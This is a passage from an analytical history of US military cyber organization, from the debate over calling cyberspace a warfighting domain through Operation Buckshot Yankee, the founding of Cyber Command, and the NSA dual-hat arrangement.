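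The Joint Chiefs of Staff's *National Military Strategy* (2004) changed the vocabulary by declaring that the armed forces must be able to operate "across the air, land, sea, space and cyberspace domains". Warner presents this change as the culmination of almost two decades of debate, but other passages in the strategy make it look less settled. The strategy also refers to "physical and information domains", and its list of the capabilities needed to apply force includes information but not cyberspace. Even so, the Pentagon repeated the list of five domains in its homeland defense strategy in July 2005, according to Government Executive's *Pentagon releases homeland defense strategy* (2005).

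### Defining the domain

In 2006 the Joint Chiefs wrote in a classified *National Military Strategy for Cyberspace Operations* that calling cyberspace a domain gave the armed forces a basis for working out how it fits into their operations. They set a goal of "strategic superiority" in it. According to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *War in the Third Domain*, their definition rested on networked systems that handle data by means of electronics and the electromagnetic spectrum.

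That wording could cover a good deal of radio equipment as well as computers. This breadth probably suited the Air Force, which was setting up its own cyber command at the time. Lani Kass, who directed the Air Force chief of staff's cyberspace task force, insisted that cyberspace was "a warfighting domain", not a mission or a technique, and that it was not just about computers.

In a 2008 memo, the deputy secretary of defense issued a narrower definition, which the rest of the department adopted. Cyberspace was now "a global domain within the information environment", consisting of connected information technology infrastructures. The memo's examples were the internet, telecommunications networks, computer systems, and embedded processors and controllers, so the chip that controls a pump or guides a missile is part of cyberspace. The new definition no longer mentioned the electromagnetic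 spectrum, and it separated cyberspace from the wider information environment around it. Cyberspace operations were now defined by where they took place, while information operations still aimed to influence an enemy's decisions by any means.

Deputy Secretary of Defense William Lynn brought the idea to a wider public in 2010 with "Defending a New Domain", an article in *Foreign Affairs*. He announced that the Pentagon had "formally recognized cyberspace as a new domain of warfare". He argued that the department needed "an appropriate organizational structure" because the military had to defend and operate within cyberspace. Cyber Command had just begun work at the time. Michael Hayden, a former director of the NSA, later recalled that the article surprised officials in other US agencies as much as it surprised some foreign readers.

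The first initiative in the department's 2011 *Strategy for Operating in Cyberspace* was to "treat cyberspace as an operational domain to organize, train, and equip". In a passage that Dorothy Denning quotes, the strategy acknowledged that cyberspace is man-made but called it "as relevant a domain" for the department as the natural ones. The claim was that cyberspace mattered as much as land or sea, not that it resembled them. By 2015 and 2018, the department's strategies assumed that cyberspace was a domain without arguing for it.

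### The three missions

The doctrine for operating in the new domain is Joint Publication 3-12, *Cyberspace Operations*, which the Joint Chiefs first issued in 2013 and revised in 2018. It divides operations into three missions based on what the commander ordering them wants to achieve, regardless of the tools or units used.

Offensive cyberspace operations project power against an opponent, for example by shutting down an air defense system's computers before a raid. Defensive cyberspace operations respond to a particular threat, usually one that has already got past a network's protections. Defenders may hunt for the intruder on their own machines or, with the right authorization, act against the outside computers the intruder is using. The remaining mission, Department of Defense Information Network (DODIN) operations, covers work to "secure, configure, operate, extend, maintain, and sustain"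 the department's networks, regardless of the specific threat.

Suppose an Army supply server has a known flaw. Installing the patch is part of DODIN operations. If an intruder gets in before the server is patched, finding and removing him is a defensive operation, and disabling the foreign server he sends commands from can be one too. Disabling the same server to slow his country's invasion of an ally would be an offensive operation, even if the operator typed identical commands.

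This scheme does not include spying as a mission. Military units exploit networks to prepare or support the other missions, and intelligence agencies do so under their own authority. The scheme also differs from Cyber Command's own list, which groups its jobs by whom they serve.

The DODIN mission is the least like warfighting, because it includes work that the staff of any large company also do, such as patching software and managing passwords. In 1998 Air Force planners called such work passive. Under current doctrine it is an operation and "cannot be considered routine", because most of the department's missions depend on it. The headquarters in charge of it describes its job as "Fight the DODIN".

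### What the label changes inside a military

Calling something a domain makes some arguments easier to win, though it confers no legal power. The clearest example is the argument over who should command. Each regional commander can reasonably have some capability for network intrusion if it is one of several ways to influence an enemy, but the case for a single commander is stronger if cyberspace is a place where an opponent can move through every region at once.

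The label also affected the competition for that job. The Air Force, which was bidding to lead, described its mission as fighting "in the Air, Space, and Cyberspace", as if the three belonged together. Branch argues that the list of five domains weakened this bid, because a service devoted to the air had no special claim to a domain that was separate from the air and equal to it. Officials around the Secretary of Defense who wanted a joint organization could use the list to argue for one.

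The list of domains could also be used to argue for a new service rather than a joint command. Domains correspond mainly to the services, and no combatant command is in charge of the land or the sea. *Cyberspace Domain*, a military student's research paper, gives the usual pairing of the Army with land, the Navy with the sea, and the Air Force with air and space. By that logic, a fifth domain needs a fifth service. Because the label was compatible with several ways of organizing the military's cyber work, Cyber Command's supporters needed other arguments as well.

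The label also changes what people accept as a normal military operation. In the report on the defense bill for 2019, members of Congress negotiating the final text saw "no logical, legal, or practical reason" to allow extensive secret military activity on land, at sea, in the air and in space but not in cyberspace, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *Congress Urges Cyber Ops Against Russia, Others*. By this reasoning, if cyberspace is a fifth domain, commanders should be able to do there whatever they may do in the other four unless someone can explain the difference.

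The domain label is tied to training and budgets because a service's job is usually described as to "organize, train, and equip". The services had lacked guidance on how to do that job for information warfare. After 2008 they had a common definition of cyberspace, and between 2010 and 2015 the Army, Air Force, Navy and Coast Guard all published documents describing their own work in terms of the cyberspace domain. Many of the first senior officers in the field came from conventional combat jobs, and these terms let them apply what they already knew. Hayden, an Air Force general, said he found the concept "liberating".

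The evidence that the label brings money is weaker. Branch cites former Secretary of Defense Ashton Carter on how the department's funding procedures make it hard to add a new task across existing organizations, which favors creating a new one. In 2015 Pentagon officials were drafting a policy to make the electromagnetic spectrum a domain too. A press report quoted in TaoSecurity's *Domain Creep?* (2015) suggested that this could bring new funding and a clearer focus to a neglected area. The report suggests that people expected a domain label to have these effects, but it does not show that the cyberspace label had them.

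A military could make all these changes without believing that cyberspace resembles land or sea. Special operations forces have no domain, yet they have had their own combatant command since 1987. And the 1998 task force could give orders about the services' networks more than five years before the Joint Chiefs called cyberspace a domain.

### Libicki's case against the domain

Martin Libicki of the RAND Corporation, a research institute that does much of its work for the military, is the label's best-known critic. In *Cyberspace Is Not a Warfighting Domain* (2012), he described a popular view that cyberspace is the new high ground, ruling all the other domains because forces everywhere depend on it. He called this the wrong way to think about cyberspace and what militaries can do there. At an Air Force Association symposium in 2011, he also warned the government not to assume it could deter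 attacks (Beidel, 2011, *Cyberwars Should Not Be Defined in Military Terms, Experts Warn*).

The way networks work strongly supports Libicki's argument. The owners of a network built it and can rebuild it, whereas neither side in a war can remove a strait or a mountain. An intruder gets in through a flaw, a careless user or an overly broad permission, and the owner can close that way in by correcting the problem. "Superiority" is also hard to define in cyberspace, because breaking into an enemy's network does little by itself to protect one's own. Officers who picture cyberspace as terrain will tend to look for an enemy to defeat, even when better engineering would protect them more.

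Libicki also had an awkward comparison for the label's defenders. The military had rushed to create a command for cyberspace but had not done so for the radio spectrum, which is arguably just as important. (The point comes from a summary by one of his admirers, giddyminds' *misleading cyber metaphors* (2015).)

Defenders of the term "domain" admit that people made cyberspace. Hayden called the other domains the work of God and this one "the creation of man". The contrast between natural and man-made domains is less sharp than it sounds, because soldiers in a city fight mostly among things that people built, and cyberspace depends on natural things such as radio waves and silicon.

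Warner offers a better argument for the term. Owners can change a single machine, but the military cannot switch off its networks for repairs or manage each device separately, because every device affects the whole. Somebody has to direct network defense continuously and in real time, and Warner argues that only military organizations have the training and equipment to do key parts of this full-time. This is a good argument for central direction but a less convincing one for the word "domain", since a power company also runs a network it can't switch off and doesn't call it a domain of war.

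Libicki (2014) also rejected the comparison with aviation, arguing that cyber war would be far less revolutionary than airpower. Weaver's version of the comparison can still hold, because he claimed only that military operations had become practical in a new setting, and by 2014 they clearly had.

The Strategy Bridge's more recent *Cyberspace is an Analogy, Not a Domain* argues for dropping the label for nearly the opposite reason. It calls the classification "fatally flawed", partly because it puts cyber operations "into too small a box". Computers are part of fighting everywhere, so on this view a separate domain makes them look like someone else's responsibility. The department answers that Cyber Command also exists to support the other commanders.

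### The metaphor and the civilian objection

Branch argues that people can easily dispute an open comparison, such as a warning of a "cyber Pearl Harbor", but are less likely to notice one built into a name. The official definition of cyberspace lists hardware, but the documents around it are full of references to terrain, borders and high ground, and these metaphors shape the arguments that follow.

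Branch's best example comes from General Paul Nakasone, who led Cyber Command from 2018. In 2019 Nakasone defended acting outside American networks by comparing it to naval patrols. "Our naval forces do not defend by staying in port," he wrote, and he applied the same logic to cyberspace. The comparison makes entering foreign computers sound as ordinary as sailing past a coast, although no state owns the high seas and every server is in some country and belongs to somebody. Nakasone's supporters can reply that the ships are only an illustration. If defenders who stay inside their own networks leave the initiative to the attacker, they have a reason to act earlier, whatever cyberspace is called.

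It is harder to show that the words changed what the government did. Branch compares the Defense Department with the Department of Homeland Security, which used the term "critical infrastructure" instead of "domain." After Russia interfered in the 2016 election, Homeland Security concentrated on protecting election systems and reorganized its cybersecurity staff into a new agency. The Defense Department's Cyber Command reportedly cut off internet access at a Russian organization on the day of the 2018 midterm elections. The difference fits Branch's theory, but the two departments also had different jobs and legal powers, and a civilian department would have been unlikely to attack a Russian network whatever words it used. Branch claims only that the language made some outcomes more likely, and the evidence supports that claim.

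The language also had effects abroad. Thomas Rid, a scholar of cyber conflict, recalls in an extract published by Hurst that a senior Red Cross lawyer wondered in 2012 whether the laws of war needed adapting to the "fifth domain". Experts who wrote the Tallinn Manuals, two studies of how international law applies to cyber operations, disagreed about whether to treat cyberspace as an extension of a state's territory. Branch warns that describing cyberspace as a space with borders may help governments such as China's justify controlling the internet within their countries.

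Homeland Security officials made the most direct objection soon after Lynn's article appeared. "Cyberspace is fundamentally a civilian space," they wrote, and they preferred to call it an ecosystem of technology, policy, practice and law. The Pentagon could easily reply that armed forces operate on land, at sea and in the air even though civilians use them too. That justifies a military role, but it does not show that the military should lead. The Army trains to fight on land, yet police normally deal with crime on land inside the United States. Calling cyberspace a domain therefore does not settle which agency should protect a bank's computers.

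## From two separate commands to one, 2000 to 2010

By January 1999, when the task force for network defense was about a month old, the Joint Chiefs had agreed to move it under Space Command and add network attack to its mission. Over the next eleven years, the Defense Department combined defense and attack, separated them, and then merged them in Cyber Command.

| From | Network defense | Network attack | Parent command |
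|---|---|---|---|
| October 1999 | Joint Task Force–Computer Network Defense | A few planners outside the task force | Space Command |
| 2000 or 2001 | Joint Task Force–Computer Network Operations | The same task force | Space Command |
| October 2002 | Joint Task Force–Computer Network Operations | The same task force | Strategic Command |
| August 2003 | Joint Task Force–Computer Network Operations | Network Attack Support Staff | Strategic Command |
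| 2004 | Joint Task Force–Global Network Operations, led by DISA's director | Joint Functional Component Command–Network Warfare, led by the NSA's director | Strategic Command |
| November 2008 | Joint Task Force–Global Network Operations, now under the attack command | Joint Functional Component Command–Network Warfare | Strategic Command |
| May 2010 | Cyber Command | Cyber Command | Strategic Command |

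### Attack and defense in one task force

In the late 1990s, the military had only what Warner calls a "relative handful" of people planning network attacks. Putting them with the defenders under Space Command gave both groups a combatant commander, which the Joint Chiefs had wanted for the task force in the long run. The move also suited officers such as Walter Rhoads, who had argued that attackers and defenders learn from each other.

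Sources disagree about when this happened. The National Security Archive's *Joint Task Force Computer Network Defense 20 Years Later* (2019) says the task force was renamed Joint Task Force–Computer Network Operations at the end of 1999 and came under Space Command in 2000. Warner dates the merger to 2000. The official history by JTF-GNO, the task force's successor, puts the move to Space Command first, in October 1999, and says the Secretary of Defense decided early in 2000 to add the attack mission. It gives two dates for the new name, October 2000 and April 1, 2001. The later date is probably when the change formally took effect, because an award to the renamed unit covers its work from that day.

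The combined task force had to settle basic questions, such as who could authorize a network attack and how to turn an intruder's tool into a dependable weapon. Many commanders knew little about network attack, so the staff had to explain its "promises and pitfalls". The task force supported more than 15 exercises and real operations, and drew up a plan for using network operations in the war on terrorism.

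Defense still took up much of the task force's time. It dealt with fast-spreading worms such as Code Red and Nimda, and after the attacks of September 11, 2001, it reconfigured the gateways between the department's networks and the internet. In November 2001 it set up a unit of in-house technical experts, which the 1998 planners had thought it wouldn't need. By October 2002 the task force had more than 100 people, about four times the original number of posts.

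The task force moved to Strategic Command on October 1, 2002, as part of a reorganization that had little to do with networks. The department dissolved Space Command and gave its missions to Strategic Command, which was also taking on missile defense and several other global tasks. The U.S. Air Force's *Cyber Task Force passes mission to Cyber Command* dates the move to 2003. It is also inconsistent about the offensive mission, saying both that the task force had it from the beginning and that the task force took it on by 2004. The task force's own history is more consistent and gives exact dates, so it is the better source here.

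### The split of 2003 and 2004

The combination lasted less than four years. In August 2003 Admiral James Ellis, who led Strategic Command, moved the attack mission to a new Network Attack Support Staff at Fort Meade, Maryland, the home of the NSA. In 2004, at Defense Secretary Donald Rumsfeld's direction, Ellis combined the defensive task force with DISA's operations center, the department's emergency response team and a center that supported satellite communications. DISA's director, Lieutenant General Harry Raduege, commanded the resulting Joint Task Force–Global Network Operations (JTF-GNO) in Arlington, Virginia. General James Cartwright, who succeeded Ellis that summer, then replaced the attack staff with a larger organization, Joint Functional Component Command–Network Warfare, and put the NSA's director in charge.

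Warner gives a simpler account, in which Rumsfeld decided in 2004 to split the task force in two so that each half could grow while both stayed under one combatant commander. According to JTF-GNO's history, the change on the defensive side was also meant to bring the people who defended the networks closer to the people who provided them.

Both reasons make sense given how small the task force was. DISA already had monitoring centers and technicians, and the NSA had people who knew how to get into foreign computers. In 1998 the services had refused to take orders from either agency, but now the agencies' directors could give orders because each also held a military command. This extended the earlier arrangement, in which the first task force's commander was also the vice director of DISA. But the split also separated the people who knew most about foreign intruders from the people responsible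 for keeping them out.

JTF-GNO took on much of the preventive work that the services had kept from the 1998 task force. Its concept of "NetOps" treated running a network, defending it and getting information to its users as one job. In 2006 JTF-GNO directed 64 network operations centers worldwide and issued almost 300 directives and warning orders. It also pushed the department to use identity cards for computer access, with over 90 percent compliance. According to an award citation, its orders cut the number of vulnerable systems by 75 percent and successful penetrations by 46 percent. Award citations tend to flatter, and this one does not say how these reductions were measured. But the orders show how much had changed since 1998, when the Navy resisted giving the first task force automatic authority over other units' systems once an alert reached INFOCON Bravo.

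### The Air Force's bid

While Strategic Command ran the two halves, the Air Force tried to become the leading service for cyber operations. On December 7, 2005, Air Force Secretary Michael Wynne and the chief of staff, General T. Michael Moseley, added cyberspace to the service's mission statement. On November 1, 2006, Moseley ordered Lieutenant General Robert Elder, who led the Eighth Air Force, to prepare to turn it into a major command for cyberspace.

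A major command is a large organization directly under Air Force headquarters, and a numbered air force such as the Eighth normally belongs to one. Neither is a combatant command. The new organization would mainly have trained and equipped Air Force people, with no authority over Army or Navy networks. But a service with a large headquarters and a trained workforce would have had a strong claim to lead any joint command that followed.

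*From Conception to Birth* (Moore, 2014) traces the plan through Air Force documents and interviews with several of the generals involved. The proposed command would have been the Air Force's first new major command in 25 years. Its supporters wanted to show that the service was serious about cyberspace, both to Congress and the other services and to airmen who saw communications specialists as mere "enablers". Some people outside the Air Force saw the plan as a "mission grab". Some within the Air Force doubted that a major command was the right way to train cyber forces, and Moore writes that Elder's own planning partly supported their doubts.

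In July 2006 the Air Force created a network operations command under the Eighth Air Force. One of its wings, renamed the 67th Network Warfare Wing, took control of network security centers that had been spread over 10 locations and had served 17 units. The Air Force also planned a career field that would let cyber specialists rise to its highest ranks.

Failures in the Air Force's handling of nuclear weapons then disrupted the plan. After 2007 the service decided to concentrate the Eighth Air Force on nuclear operations, so it could no longer host the proposed command. A provisional headquarters under Major General William Lord kept planning. In 2008 Defense Secretary Robert Gates forced Wynne and Moseley out, and their successors suspended the work almost immediately. They settled on a numbered air force, the 24th, under Air Force Space Command. That command trained and equipped the service's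 space forces and was separate from the joint Space Command dissolved in 2002. The Air Force activated the 24th in 2009.

Moore concludes that this outcome resulted from bargaining within the organization, and that the 24th was much weaker than the command Wynne had envisioned. But he finds little evidence that a major command would have done the work better. The nuclear failures, though unrelated to cyberspace, removed the two main sponsors of the most ambitious single-service plan shortly before Gates decided who should control network operations. The Air Force might have lost anyway, because both halves of the joint organization already worked for Strategic Command, and giving one service the lead would have revived the old argument about outsiders running a service's networks.

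### Operation Buckshot Yankee

In October 2008, NSA analysts found a hostile program on one of the military's classified networks. Ellen Nakashima reported in the Washington Post in December 2011 that they noticed it because it was "beaconing", or trying to contact its maker for instructions. *Lynn Outlines Cyber Threats, Defensive Measures* (Daniel, 2010) reports that Deputy Defense Secretary William Lynn called it the most significant breach of US military computers ever. The Defense Department had relied on keeping classified networks almost entirely separate from the internet. In the Council on Foreign Relations talk *Foreign Affairs Live Pentagon's New Cyberstrategy*, Lynn said that until then officials "did not think our classified networks could be penetrated".

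The program, called agent.btz, could cross the gap between networks on removable drives. It copied itself from an infected computer to any drive plugged into it, and from the drive to the next computer. A Windows feature automatically started programs on newly connected drives, so the user did not have to open anything. Anyone who used a drive to move files from an infected unclassified machine to a classified one would infect the classified machine too. Lynn wrote that the infection began with a flash drive in a laptop at a base in the Middle East and spread through a network run by Central Command.

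The NSA had a remedy within a day. The program was checking for instructions, so the analysts worked out how to send it one to shut itself down. Nakashima reported that they drove a server to a nearby DISA office the next afternoon to test the idea, since a careless fix could have disabled software that commanders were using in Afghanistan and Iraq. The instruction worked on the test server.

Cleaning the rest of the department's computers took about 14 months. The military called the effort Operation Buckshot Yankee, and JTF-GNO coordinated it. According to the award citation for its first four months, the threat had put more than 2.5 million computers at risk, and the work reached organizations in 99 countries. Finding those computers was a large part of the problem. General Kevin Chilton, then head of Strategic Command, asked how many computers of each kind were on the network and how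 staff had configured them. *Insiders Doubt 2008 Pentagon Hack Was Foreign Spy Attack* (Shachtman, 2010) quotes him as saying that he "couldn't get an answer in over a month".

The department banned thumb drives and similar devices from November 2008 until February 2010, which stopped the program's main means of spreading. The ban also annoyed officers in the field, who, as Nakashima reported, used the drives to move combat imagery and reports. The department sped up the installation of software that monitors individual machines for intruders, and made security training and updates mandatory.

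Some officials wanted to go further and disable the program on computers outside the military's networks, including some in other countries. Nakashima reported that senior officials rejected this because the program appeared to be used for spying rather than attack. An officer who worked on the clean-up told Shachtman that some of his colleagues had wanted to "reach out and touch someone", but that investigators were still examining the evidence months later.

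### Doubts about a foreign attack

The public first heard of the infection in November 2008 from Danger Room, a Wired magazine blog. The Los Angeles Times then reported that President George W. Bush had been briefed and that officials suspected Russian involvement. NDTV's *How spy used flash drive to infect US military computers* notes that Lynn's 2010 article in *Foreign Affairs* was the first official confirmation. Lynn wrote that a foreign intelligence agency had put the code on the drive.

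Several people who had worked on Buckshot Yankee were not convinced. Agent.btz was a variant of a three-year-old worm, SillyFDC, which the security company Symantec had put in its lowest risk category in 2007. Russian hackers had used the code before, but one officer told Shachtman that its source was "never clear". Shachtman also asked why a spy agency would send something so weak. Because the classified networks had so few connections to the internet, the program's maker would have had trouble sending it commands, receiving stolen files, or even learning that it had infected them.

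Lynn told Shachtman that the program "was tied to a foreign intelligence service" but declined to give the evidence. He agreed that the program was not the most capable threat, but said this "kind of makes the point" that the department needed a new strategy if something so simple could compromise its networks.

The program may have come from a foreign service without being aimed at Central Command. Officials told Nakashima that somebody had probably used a drive in an infected computer at an internet café and later plugged it into a classified machine. A spy agency could have spread the program around the region and reached that machine by chance. This would fit both Lynn's claim and the crude method, but the published evidence does not settle it. Nobody has shown publicly that any secrets were lost. The evidence of weak defenses is much stronger. A worm that Symantec considered a very low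 risk had spread through classified networks, and the general responsible for defending them could not find out how many computers he had.

### Why Gates merged the two halves

Within weeks of the discovery, Gates put JTF-GNO under the control of the attack command at Fort Meade. His memo, dated November 12, 2008, made the change effective immediately, according to Inside Defense's *Gates directs realignment of military cyberwarfare shops*. The director of the NSA now commanded both organizations, although each kept its own name and staff.

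The timing seems to support the view that the infection caused the merger. Lynn called the infection a "seminal moment" that led to a new approach, and Nakashima's investigation described it as central to the creation of Cyber Command. It could plausibly have led to a merger in particular because JTF-GNO was responsible for defending the networks, but the NSA found the intruder and devised the remedy. This helped the NSA's case for bringing attack and defense together under its director.

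Warner, who has served as Cyber Command's historian, explains the decision differently. He writes that "modest operational successes" by both organizations helped convince Gates in 2008 that a single commander could and should lead them. Warner does not name the successes, and most of the attack command's would have been secret. On the defensive side, he could cite JTF-GNO's many directives or its claim that the worms that hurt businesses in those years had little effect on military operations.

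Success alone is a weak argument for a merger, since two organizations that do well separately could stay separate. But Warner's account helps explain why Gates could act so quickly. By 2008 both organizations had senior commanders, working staffs and a common superior at Strategic Command. In 1998 the department took months to decide who should be in charge of network defense, partly because it had no such organizations to build on.

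Shachtman reported that senior officers were already considering consolidation before November 2008, and that Buckshot Yankee "turbo-charged" the process. The infection probably did speed up the merger and strengthen the NSA's position. Lynn had a reason to stress the infection because he was presenting a new command and strategy to the public. He told Shachtman that he had disclosed it "to highlight the policy responses".

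The merger could also fix only part of what had gone wrong. Putting the NSA's analysts and JTF-GNO under one commander could get warnings to the defenders faster, but that alone would not give Chilton a count of his computers, because the services and agencies still bought and ran most of them.

### The order of 2009 and the launch of 2010

Gates signed the order for a new command on June 23, 2009. The Department of Defense's *Establishment of a Subordinate Unified U.S. Cyber Command Under U.S. Strategic Command* (2009) directed Strategic Command to create it, have it working by October 2009, bring it to full capability by October 2010, and close both JTF-GNO and the attack command before then. Gates preferred Fort Meade for the headquarters, so the defensive staff would no longer be based with DISA. He planned to recommend that the NSA director also lead Cyber Command and receive a fourth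 star, the highest rank in the peacetime military.

DISA's director lost his military command but kept the agency, which would give Cyber Command technical help. The services kept their own networks and people. Each had to name a component that would work for Cyber Command, much as they had for the 1998 task force, and they chose these:

- Army Cyber Command
- Fleet Cyber Command, which the Navy also called the Tenth Fleet
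- Marine Forces Cyber Command
- the 24th Air Force

The services and the other combatant commands remained responsible for carrying out Cyber Command's directions on their own networks. For example, Cyber Command could order a patch on an Army server, but an Army administrator would usually install it.

Gates's order stated that it "reinforces but does not expand" Strategic Command's powers over military cyber operations, which Strategic Command would delegate to Cyber Command in stages. At the launch, officials said the department's mission was not growing, according to the U.S. Air Force's *Gates establishes U.S. Cyber Command, names first commander*. But the Los Angeles Times' *Military command created to oversee cyberspace* had reported in June 2009 that experts expected an independent command to follow, as it did in 2018.

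Cyber Command missed its first deadline by more than seven months because the Senate had not yet confirmed Lieutenant General Keith Alexander, the NSA's director, as its commander. It began work on May 21, 2010. U.S. Strategic Command's *USCYBERCOM Announcement Message* (2010) explains that Cyber Command took over the attack command's work immediately but absorbed JTF-GNO gradually, which remained under Alexander's control in the meantime. Some officers held equivalent jobs in both organizations during the transition. Strategic Command continued to help with administration that Cyber Command could not yet do itself. JTF-GNO closed on September 7.

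Two weeks later Chilton advised Gates not to declare Cyber Command fully capable on October 1. In U.S. Strategic Command's *Full Operational Capability of US Cyber Command* (2010), he wrote that the headquarters staff was ready but there were too few cyber forces to carry out attacks or support the other commanders' plans. Alexander also lacked adequate authority for all his assigned missions. The department still declared full capability that fall.

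The new command was short of people. The two organizations merged to form it brought just over 500 posts, while planners expected the headquarters to need more than 900 by 2012. Admiral Michael Rogers, who succeeded Alexander in 2014, told Congress in 2015 that the command's builders had cut "manning to the bone" and gone without important support functions to get it operating as fast as possible.

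## One leader for Cyber Command and the National Security Agency

When Keith Alexander became the first head of Cyber Command in 2010, he kept his job as director of the NSA. Every permanent commander since has held both posts, an arrangement known as the "dual-hat". NSA directors had led the military's network attack organization since 2004, but many officials expected the larger Cyber Command to get its own leader once it could manage without the NSA's help. Officials under two presidents have tried and failed to separate the jobs.

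### What Cyber Command borrowed

Senior American officers often hold two posts at once. For example, the general who runs US European Command also commands NATO's military operations. Cyber Command's commander is unusual because his other job is running the NSA, an intelligence agency that serves the whole government. As commander, he takes orders from the Secretary of Defense, which came through Strategic Command until 2018. As NSA director, he also works for the Secretary but has to meet the priorities of the Director of National Intelligence, who oversees the US intelligence agencies. Each organization has its own deputy, and the NSA's deputy oversees much of the agency's daily work.

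*Defense Cybersecurity* (2017), by Congress's auditors at the Government Accountability Office (GAO), reports defense officials' original reasons for the shared leader. They wanted Cyber Command to start work sooner by using the NSA's tools and infrastructure, and they wanted one person in charge of the Defense Department's work in cyberspace.

The new command had its headquarters beside the NSA at Fort Meade and relied on the agency's staff, facilities and networks. The NSA also developed and tested tools for it and helped train its teams. According to Robert Chesney, a law professor at the University of Texas, the command also relied on the NSA for staging servers, the intermediate computers from which operators reach a target. In *Separating NSA and CYBERCOM?* (2017), he calls the sharing "pretty much a one-way street". An agreement between the NSA and Strategic Command set out what the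 support cost.

The most valuable thing the NSA lent Cyber Command was probably its "accesses", the hidden footholds it had already gained in foreign networks. A new command can buy servers and hire programmers, but to gain a foothold it has to find a way into a network, learn how the network works and avoid discovery, sometimes for years. Alexander told Congress in 2013, in testimony that Warner quotes, that cyber offense requires "a deep, persistent and pervasive presence on adversary networks". The NSA already had that presence because it needed it for spying.

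The NSA had the skills to damage foreign computers but lacked the legal authority to do so as part of a military campaign. War on the Rocks, a national security website, describes the early Cyber Command as essentially an arm of the NSA that supplied this authority under Title 10 of the US Code.

The legal line between Title 10 and Title 50 still applied when one officer led both organizations. They could share infrastructure only within limits they had both agreed to, and Cyber Command officials told GAO that they tracked the money the NSA spent on their behalf, as laws and regulations required. The officer also had to keep his two roles separate. As NSA director, he could decide that the agency would give up a source, but he needed military authority to order the attack.

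### One decision with one leader or two

Suppose the NSA is secretly reading messages on a server that an enemy army uses to direct its supply trucks. Cyber Command wants to disable the server on the night of an American ground attack, so that the trucks receive no new orders. Both the spying and the disabling depend on the same access to the server, which took NSA analysts a year to gain.

The shared leader asks both staffs to make their case. The NSA's analysts say they learn from the server where the enemy is storing ammunition, and they have no other source for this. If the server fails, the enemy will probably investigate and may find the NSA's hidden software, which the agency is also using in two other countries. Cyber Command's planners expect to delay the trucks for about two days, until the enemy switches to telephones. The delay could save lives during the ground attack.

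The leader can look for a way to get most of the military gain while losing less intelligence. He might ask whether aircraft could cut the server's power instead, or whether his operators could make the failure look like an ordinary fault. If neither will work, but the analysts can copy the stored messages and remove their software first, he approves the attack for the first night of the ground operation and no earlier. The attack may still need higher approval, but he has settled the dispute between the NSA and Cyber Command himself.

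With two leaders, the NSA's director might object to an attack that Cyber Command's commander insisted on. Chesney argues that without an agreed procedure for settling such disputes, Cyber Command would usually win. The command could attack a server at any time while the NSA was reading its messages, and the attack would end the spying. To prevent this, the NSA's director would have to learn of the plan in time and persuade somebody senior to stop it.

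Chesney's argument assumes that Cyber Command can already use the foothold. If the command had to ask for it, an independent NSA director could refuse, and the NSA would have the advantage. So the likely winner depends partly on how many footholds Cyber Command has gained for itself.

A formal procedure could avoid both outcomes, but the officials who would naturally settle the dispute are not neutral. Cyber Command would probably distrust a decision by the Director of National Intelligence, and the NSA might distrust one by the Secretary of Defense. A committee would need equal votes for the military and intelligence sides, plus someone to break ties. Chesney suggests the national security adviser for that role. In the example, the committee would also have to meet before the ground attack began.

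A single leader can make decisions faster but may favor one organization over the other, and few outsiders would know. Chesney notes that some people think the dual-hat favors the NSA's spying. Others worry that military needs will come first. The first three commanders had substantial experience in intelligence, which somewhat supports the first view. A single leader also cannot settle objections from other intelligence agencies. Ashton Carter, defense secretary from 2015 to 2017, complained that the intelligence community delayed useful operations even under the dual-hat.

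### What the auditors found in 2017

GAO collected the Defense Department's views on the dual-hat between June 2016 and August 2017. Its staff read briefing papers that the Joint Staff and Cyber Command had written for their own leaders, and interviewed officials from Cyber Command, the NSA and the office of the department's chief information officer. They also sent ten questions about the arrangement to 25 parts of the department and grouped the answers into three advantages and five disadvantages.

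| Point | Who raised it | Reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Advantage: closer coordination | Several parts of the department | Leaders can see how both organizations work and plan tools and tests together |
| Advantage: faster decisions | Several, including the NSA and Cyber Command | One person settles disputes that might otherwise go to the Secretary of Defense or the Director of National Intelligence |
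| Advantage: efficient use of resources | Several, including the NSA and Cyber Command | The two can share infrastructure and training |
| Disadvantage: unfair priority | Cyber Command, reporting other commands' worries | The NSA may help Cyber Command before other commands |
| Disadvantage: exposed tools | NSA officials | Cyber Command's heavy use of NSA tools makes it likelier that somebody will discover them |
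| Disadvantage: too much for one person | Defense officials, including some at the NSA and Cyber Command | The number of operations will grow |
| Disadvantage: tension between staffs | NSA and Cyber Command officials | Spying and military action cannot always both succeed against the same target |
| Disadvantage: unclear spending | Defense officials | Staff may not understand who is paying for what |

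The list records what officials thought, but it can't show which side is stronger. GAO didn't measure how many decisions the dual-hat arrangement had sped up or how many tools it had exposed, and it made no recommendation on whether to keep the arrangement. The Defense Department had no official position either.

The response to the questions was also patchy. Fourteen of the 25 organizations answered them in full: Cyber Command, six combatant commands, four combat support agencies and three offices under the Secretary of Defense. Nine gave background information but no views on the advantages and disadvantages, and two did not reply. None of the four services was among the 14, although they supplied Cyber Command's forces. (A department-wide answer was meant to reflect the views of all 25.)

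Chesney criticized GAO for leaving out the Office of the Director of National Intelligence, which had a direct interest in what would happen to the NSA's sources. He correctly expected readers to mistake a summary of the Pentagon's opinions for a general verdict.

He also questioned some of the disadvantages. The claim about exposed tools attracted the most attention because a group called the Shadow Brokers had recently published hacking tools stolen from the NSA, and attackers had used one of them in WannaCry and NotPetya, two destructive malware outbreaks. Every use of a tool could expose it, but Cyber Command borrowed the NSA's tools because it had too few of its own, and it would have needed them under a separate commander too. Chesney thought the department may have meant to make a better argument, that easy borrowing had removed the pressure on Cyber Command to build its own tools.

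His objection to the point about tension is also sound. The staffs conflict because they want different things from the same foreign computers, and separate leaders would not change that. The two strongest disadvantages are therefore probably the workload and the command's continued dependence.

Two House committees had meanwhile told the Pentagon to assess the dual-hat arrangement and recommend a course of action by November 1, 2016. It never did, and officials told GAO that a new law had made the assessment unnecessary. GAO disagreed, because the law had not canceled the committees' request.

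### The attempts to separate the jobs

In 2013, an outside panel recommended that the NSA and Cyber Command have separate leaders and that civilians be eligible to run the NSA. President Obama had set up the panel, called the President's Review Group, after former NSA contractor Edward Snowden leaked documents about the agency's surveillance. The panel also recommended making the part of the NSA that protected US systems a separate agency, because people who have found a way into a system may be reluctant to have anyone patch it.

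The group was mainly concerned with civilian control. Soldiers, terrorists and ordinary Americans now used the same phones and software, so decisions about intercepting their communications affected far more than military operations. The group doubted that anyone designing the NSA from scratch would give it so many roles.

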